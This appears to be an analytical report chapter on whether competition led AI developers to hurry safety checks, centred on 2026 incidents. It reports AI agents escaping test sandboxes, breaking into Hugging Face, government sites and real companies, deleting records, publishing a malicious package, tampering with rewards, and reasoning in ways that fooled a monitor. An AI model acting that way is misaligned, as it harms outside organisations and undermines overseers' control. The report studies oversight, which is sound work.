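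A trial can miss risks too. A few thousand harmless refunds are weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster, and fraudsters may ignore a small trial and wait for the full launch. The people running the trial may also want it to succeed. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) warns that those best placed to discover a technology's harms, such as private laboratories, may have little incentive to report them truthfully to a regulator. A project team whose bonus depends on the launch has a similar problem, so someone outside the team should judge the results.

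### Telling a rational gamble from a mistake

The outcome of a single launch is a poor guide to whether the decision was sensible, because the shop that skips its review still has a 95% chance of avoiding the large loss, and the one that completes its review can still be unlucky.

Records from before the launch are more useful. A company that gambled deliberately should have estimates of the possible loss, the cost of delay and how much a review would reduce the risk, as well as a reason for rejecting a reversible trial. Using the table's figures, a shop that launched at once because of a rival would have made a mistake if a trial had been possible, since the trial was $310,000 cheaper.

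Another sign is whether the decision changes when the circumstances do. If the rival postpones its launch by two months, the $400,000 cost disappears and the review becomes worthwhile again. A manager who was responding rationally to the rival would then reinstate the review, while one who skips reviews out of habit, or because they are a nuisance, would still skip it.

The company can also check its estimates afterwards. If its earlier late launches lost hardly any customers, the $400,000 was probably too high, and fear of the rival led to a mistake. Estimates of rare losses take much longer to check. If 100 launches each carry a 5% risk, about five should end in a serious loss. If 15 do, the companies badly underestimated the risk. Few companies have enough launches to check this, though an insurer might cover enough of them.

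Choi proposes testing the model by comparing companies. The model predicts that as AI improves, companies with severe potential losses and weak controls will expand their use of it more slowly than others, or reduce it, and that this effect will be weaker in companies with better controls. If the exposed companies expand just as fast as the rest, they may be misjudging the risk, passing it on to others or responding to rivals. Telling these explanations apart would require data on who bears the losses and how much competition each company faces. The 2026 surveys do not report what organisations expected to lose by waiting.

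A decision can pass all these tests and still be bad for other people. If customers would bear $12 million of the loss and no trial is possible, the shop gains $60,000 on average by skipping the review, while its customers' expected losses rise by $360,000.

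## June to September 2026: unauthorised actions by agents and the pauses that followed

During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies paused some of their work. They compete fiercely and have published long accounts of what went wrong, so these cases are useful for examining whether competition led to missing or hurried checks.

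### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that let them install software packages but were supposed to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers get to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the attack came from a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

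The agents were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

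OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
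| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to link its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its agents were involved. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

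The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the state's claims that about 700 agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

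The isolation failed partly because the agents found flaws that nobody had known about. But people also had chances to stop the tests, most clearly on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. According to the state, OpenAI mistook the suspicious activity for part of the evaluation. The mistake is believable, since the agents' task was to look for security flaws. OpenAI also had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on its employees' coding agents and much less on research. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

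### Whether haste explains OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's account of the 27 June decision doesn't mention a deadline or a rival. A launch deadline is also an unlikely explanation because one of the two models was a prototype that would never go on sale, and OpenAI was already selling a version of the other with full safeguards when it published its report.

The restart on 7 July looks more like haste. Two days earlier, staff had found that agents had the highest level of control over an internal service. Staff blocked the routes they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A company competing with others has a reason to keep such interruptions short, even when the research leads to a product only indirectly.

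Overconfidence would explain the restart just as well as competition. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another, so they may have believed that two days of repairs were enough. A monopoly with the same belief would also have restarted. It would suggest competition if there were evidence that someone had argued for a longer stop and a manager had refused because of the schedule.

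The outside investigation was not designed to find such evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents did and why. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the alert of 27 June and the repairs of 5 and 6 July. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations into how agents' motives arise from their training and deployment conditions. An investigation into competition would also have to examine managers' motives.

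The attack is weak evidence of how often the agents OpenAI sells would do the same. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell by more than 99% when it ran with the commercial product's instructions and software. It also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked. OpenAI ran both tests itself, after the attack.

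### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. On 30 July it reported three incidents, and later added a fourth. All four took place in security exercises built by the same outside partner, in which Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

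| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
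| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The earliest of the other three happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Nobody had properly checked that the environment was offline, and the partner's tests had no monitor that could stop a run. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records afterwards. A random 10% sample of runs, for example, would have had only about an even chance of including any of the seven in which Claude attacked a real system.

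The first search was also too narrow. It covered about 141,000 records and missed the January incident, which staff found while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed the internet was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, and now thinks Claude tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was willing to risk harm to finish its task. The company says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

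In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. More capable models are therefore not necessarily more reckless, although a 30% rate would be alarming in an agent with real authority. Anthropic warns that results from a simulation may not apply to real systems.

The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic tested. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion. That failure supports Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's explanations from the auto mode classifier.

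### A backlog of training environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives the best evidence in these cases that work outpaced review. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in training environments and receives feedback that changes its later behaviour. A model that can get good feedback by cheating may learn to cheat.

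By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments "faster than our systems could vet them". People had to judge each one that the software flagged, and faults piled up faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

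Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its task and tampered with its own rewards, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. But a later analysis found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The biased reasoning also did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it.

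Two steps in the argument that competition led to the break-ins are therefore weakly supported. Anthropic has good evidence that it made environments too fast to check them, but only a hypothesis that this contributed to the attacks, and it does not say why it was working so fast. Two obvious possible reasons are rivalry with OpenAI and better AI tools that let engineers produce more, as they did at the software company whose output of code doubled. Neither would explain why nobody made sure that the partner's tests were offline, a quick check that Anthropic believes would have prevented all four incidents.

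### Other developers and government websites

Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had gone onto the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The Swiss news report *Nach Hacks*, from cash.ch, also lists Google among the developers whose AI entered other companies' systems during tests. Far less is known about these two cases, including which checks failed.

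OpenAI's agents also exceeded their instructions on government websites in several incidents that summer, which the company disclosed on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents found access keys for data at the US Department of Education, though they collected only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The outside evaluator Transluce said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

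An incident abroad may have been more serious. Infobae reports that California alleges agents gained unauthorised access to a foreign government's databases containing health information. Inc. Russia's list of the incidents in the lawsuit includes one involving Australian government websites. Neither outlet explains what permissions the agents had or how long they went unnoticed.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026)). California counts at least 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents in its tests, of which only 27 were public before the lawsuit. The two figures do not conflict, because the first counts organisations notified and the second counts losses of control.

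### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first response was to shut things down. On 20 July it closed the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and blocked ExploitGym. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the attack, along with models derived from it. Broader pauses followed:

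| What stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller tests, and more evidence that the model behaves as intended |
| Outside cyber evaluations of Anthropic's unreleased models | Until some time before 31 August | Testers commit to new safety practices |
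| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A monitor that blocks escapes, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attacks by its own agents, followed by repairs |

Another reason OpenAI gave for the August pause was that early tests suggested its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* in September that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

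Anthropic's new practices for outside testers address what had gone wrong. Before each evaluation, testers should check that the environment is offline and that every task has a solution. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, state what it may attack and monitor it throughout. Anthropic had resumed outside evaluations on these terms by 31 August.

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got answers from an outside chatbot although it should have had no internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It then set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after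 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI has fixed these problems and now trains its most advanced models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages.

California says this pause lasted only five days. The two sides seem to be counting from different dates, since 1 October is 11 days after the incident but six days after OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. In late October, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*). Training had already resumed by then, though they may have found the vulnerabilities before it resumed.

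### Whether the pauses are evidence against a race

Competition did not make pausing impossible. OpenAI paused even though it later said that doing so hurt its competitive position. Nolan (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic, described there as OpenAI's "bitter rival", had paused some training too.

Anthropic's work in the spring is in some ways better evidence, because it began before anyone had exposed these incidents. In April, the company put security ahead of its other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, a delay Anthropic accepted while its rivals were free to carry on. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented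 the engineers' move as news in September. The effort still missed the outside evaluations, where one of Anthropic's models attacked a real organisation in April.

The pauses were short and partial. OpenAI said in August that it had not paused all research or all training, and that it had not paused its products for customers. Its two training pauses totalled 25 days, about half the seven weeks that the median leading model stays in the lead. That would be a considerable loss if each day of paused training delayed the next release by a day and rivals kept to their schedules. But OpenAI could use the time for other research, and Anthropic's pause seems to have overlapped with OpenAI's first, which would have reduced the advantage either company gave the other. It is unclear how much revenue the pauses cost.

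A company might also pause for selfish reasons. OpenAI's agents had taken over parts of its infrastructure and read its passwords, so continuing would have put its research at risk. Unlike players in the two-player race game, real developers can suffer a setback before the finish, so even a developer that cares only about winning can lose more by continuing than by waiting. By September, lawmakers and technical experts were also pressing for a slowdown.

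The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain this way. In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company gives up more by withholding a finished product than by interrupting training for a few days, since customers would have started paying for the product within weeks. Even so, OpenAI had reason to fear another incident, which could have harmed it more than a missed release. Inc. Russia mentions reports in November that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was delayed, but OpenAI had not confirmed any link to the incidents.

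These events rule out the strongest version of the claim, that competition prevents a leading developer from ever stopping. They are consistent with a weaker version, that competition makes each stop shorter than it would otherwise be. Testing the weaker version would require knowing how long OpenAI's security staff wanted to wait in July and September, and whether anyone overruled them.

### New rules for stopping, and a lawsuit

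In June, an OpenAI test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This makes it harder for a schedule to influence the decision, because the default in cases of doubt is now to pause.

OpenAI has also proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. If such a rule had applied on 7 July, OpenAI would have needed a structured argument that agents could not escape again. Reviewers could have asked about the internet access in May and the alert in June, and OpenAI probably could not have answered in two days. The rule would have helped less if the managers who wanted to restart had also judged the argument.

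For that reason, it matters who else can examine the evidence. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents is broader in some respects, because it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

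California's lawsuit makes the most direct accusation about motive. When he filed it on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has tested these allegations. Wanting to grow also differs somewhat from fearing a rival, since a monopoly may want to grow too.

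AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Similar failures at four developers might mean that agents had become more able than anyone expected, or equally that all four developers were under the same pressure to hurry. Before suing, the state ordered OpenAI to provide information. It says it received a 14-page letter about events that were already public, without the documents it had requested. Internal messages about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July could show whether anyone cited a deadline or a competitor, if a court makes OpenAI hand them over.

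## July to December 2026: proposals and agreements to slow down together

A developer that pauses alone risks letting its rivals overtake it. From July 2026, employees and executives of the leading developers proposed ways to slow down together, and by mid-October outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. These measures let more people see how developers check their models, but none of them sets a minimum time for the checks.

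### What an agreement needs

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. A developer in that position would race even if it were certain that its rivals would wait. A developer that would wait if its rivals did has a different problem, because it doesn't know whether they will. A player in the two-player race game is in this second position at a setback risk of 0.6.

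Reliable information may be enough to remove a developer's doubts about its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it. No developer knows for certain which kind of rival it faces, so a sound agreement would provide both reliable information and such a penalty.

An agreement to slow down would also need a common measure of pace. If developers promise only to take adequate time, one can take two weeks and another three months. They could instead agree on weeks of testing, on computing power used for research, or on results a model must achieve before training continues. Release dates alone are a poor guide to compliance, because a developer can hold back one model while training the next at full speed.

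*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why it matters whether firms can see each other's unreleased systems. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

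If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both keep exactly to the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. In the simplest version, the disaster rate λ is constant above the threshold, and pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, racing raises profit growth from 10% to 20% a year. Pacing together is therefore better for both firms if the disaster rate is above 10% a year.

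Neither firm gains much by speeding up if its rival can see it happen, because the rival speeds up too and the lead doesn't grow. Fudenberg and Koh find that lasting restraint is still impossible when the disaster rate is low. When the rate is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate rates, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so the firms may keep racing only because each expects the other to.

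Restraint is harder to sustain if firms see each other's progress only after deployment. If deployment comes six months after development, a firm that secretly goes from half speed to full speed gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed progress before its rival can react. With the values above, this lead would raise the firm's profit by about 13% once it deploys and cut its rival's by about 7%. A longer delay increases the incentive to cheat.

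The model's main assumption is that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. But a developer that slows product work can move staff to safety work, as Anthropic did in the spring, which would make pacing more attractive than it is in the model. The model also requires the disaster to hurt both firms. When an agent leaks one shop's customer files, the developer's rivals may lose nothing, so in the model they have no reason to slow down over ordinary security failures.

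### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The purpose was to have "the option to buy time" to deal with risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

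The letter committed nobody to a longer test. It may have reduced doubt, since each developer learned that senior people at its rivals wanted the option of slowing down, though those rivals might never use it. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, arguing that developers should slow down now. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants developers to spend more time on safeguards without stopping training altogether.

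His plan has three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

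Only the second and third steps could give every developer more time for checks. The first is meant to make such limits verifiable. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei advising companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because legislation is slow.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to adopt the first step. Elon Musk also supported the call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

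### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The first embedded evaluators have started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and Amodei confirmed in November that the work was under way. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, but described most of the work as still to come.

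The terms differ considerably. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds details about access to employees.

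| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Tools and systems similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data and systems chosen for each assessment |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who lack prior approval |
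| Publishing | No prior approval, with redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What employees say | No special rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing it |

METR is the only evaluator with this much access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

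METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

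Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody in the pilot has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but is welcome.

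An evaluator who could read the Slack messages might discover that a manager had shortened a test because of a rival's launch. The evaluator could not learn this from a model's training data.

Altman's quick pledge gives some support to the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition can also raise standards. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies usually take more interest in the practice afterward. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day and offered narrower access two months later, so competition may improve public promises more than the terms of access.

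Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to developers' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has disclosed the social ties and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. The October terms meet part of this criticism because they let METR publish without approval and say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive, but they do not give it authority to stop a training run. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably hire more people, but the funding does not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing access.

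Evaluators also become a target for anyone who wants a developer's secrets, which is a reason to limit what evaluators hold. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic keeps most details of its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

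An agreement on pace would not require them to share such details. An evaluator could tell every party only whether a developer had stayed within an agreed limit on research. METR already works with both companies, but they have not agreed on a limit for it to check.

### The White House Accord and a model of its effect

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the Accord as committing them to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. It therefore covers the quality of checks but lets each company decide how long they take. OpenAI presented its November pilot as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

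Gan's model suggests that the Accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. In the model, three developers divide their computing power among research, safety work and customers. They race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe when they compete, compared with 69 months and a 4.1% chance under a common rule on research.

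Better safety work reduces the risk much less without a limit on speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. If only one developer adopted the slower pace, its rivals would also slow down, but not by as much.

The common rule is extremely strict, however. If *x* is the share of computing power spent on research and *T* is the length of the period in months, Gan's main settings give

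2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

| Share spent on research | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 months |
| 25% | 22 months |
| 5% | 33 months |
| 1% | 46 months |
| About 0.06% (common rule) | 69 months |

Halving research adds only four months, partly because the developers' total computing power doubles every six months. To reach 69 months, they would have to start by almost stopping research, which is far from what Amodei means by pacing.

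The most important assumption in Gan's model is that each developer chooses one share of its computing power to spend on research and keeps to it throughout. Gan uses the 18 months and the 75% risk as illustrations, not estimates, and takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At a 75% risk, the contest to win explains 65% of the extra danger from racing, averaged over two ways of calculating it, and at a 25% risk it explains 44%. These percentages don't measure how much competition matters in reality, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that developers in the model would spend half their computing power on research.

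Gan also finds that if all developers published every advance immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without agreeing on speed, because none could get ahead. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Rules with legal force

Laws can add the penalties that the Accord lacks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its sale in the EU.

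These rules could improve the quality of checks, but none of them sets a common pace. The audits are also yearly, so if the leading model keeps changing about every seven weeks, around seven models will take the lead between one audit and the next. An audit can still establish whether a developer follows its own procedures for all of its models.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is more. A developer might accept the fine if it expected to gain more by breaking a rule, but it would find a ban on sales much harder to ignore.

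In November, Amodei proposed going further, outlining American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider system for pacing development. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei regards the five as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. The speed limits and the pacing system would slow development, but they are only proposals so far.

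### The case against slowing down together

President Trump has rejected any measure to slow AI. On the day he signed the Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" it, AP reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support his view, since they show that a developer can stop without an agreement. But those pauses were short, and an agreement might have let the companies pause for longer without falling too far behind competitors.

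China is a harder problem because an agreement among American developers would not bind Chinese ones. Gan's common rule would add 51 months, and a rival country that started a year behind and kept racing would be ahead well before those months were over. Amodei shares this concern and rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would use export controls on advanced chips and better protection against model theft to preserve the American lead, so that developers could use some of that lead to work on safety. How much time this would give them depends on the size of the lead and how well the controls work.

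The United States and China have also agreed on an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomes. Either government can use it to warn the other that an agent has escaped, but it doesn't provide information about how fast either country is training its next agent.

Common rules could also protect large companies from smaller ones. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention might mainly preserve the leading firms' profits. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue from a developer that earns $50 billion, but 10% from one that earns $50 million. A shared speed limit can also keep companies in their current order, which gives the leader a reason to support it.

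The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, adds to this suspicion. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign a letter defending openness that was published shortly before "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on such models. Its concern about misuse may be sincere, but restrictions on open models would also remove some of its cheapest competitors.

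Careful design can reduce the danger. Rules that apply only to the largest developers spare smaller ones the cost of audits. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader loses by waiting. Under a rule like this, the ranking of firms could still change, but the companies with the most influence over what gets signed would have to give up the most.

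Competition law is another obstacle. When rivals agree to delay their products, customers have less choice and may pay more, so the law treats many such agreements as cartels. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies can probably share a method for testing sandboxes with little legal risk. A shared release calendar would be much riskier, but it is closer to what a developer needs if it will wait only when its rivals wait. A law that set the same minimum requirements for all developers would make a private agreement unnecessary.

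### Organisations that use agents

Nearly all of these measures apply to developers. The online shop could give its refund agent write access to the whole billing database without breaking the Accord or any promise in Amodei's plan. The EU's AI Act is a partial exception, since it also places duties on organisations that use AI for listed high-risk purposes such as hiring, but the list does not include ordinary refunds.

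A slower pace of releases would still help the shop indirectly. Suppose a better model appears every seven weeks, the shop switches to it at once, and each security review takes six weeks. The shop then runs a fully reviewed model only one week in seven. If releases came every 14 weeks, the shop could run a fully reviewed model for eight of those weeks, or 57% of the time, with the same security staff.

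Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Its advice for organisations that deploy agents is to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, and to test agents before deploying them.

Because the framework is voluntary, it helps most when organizations give agents too much access out of ignorance or convenience, and least when they do so because they fear a rival.
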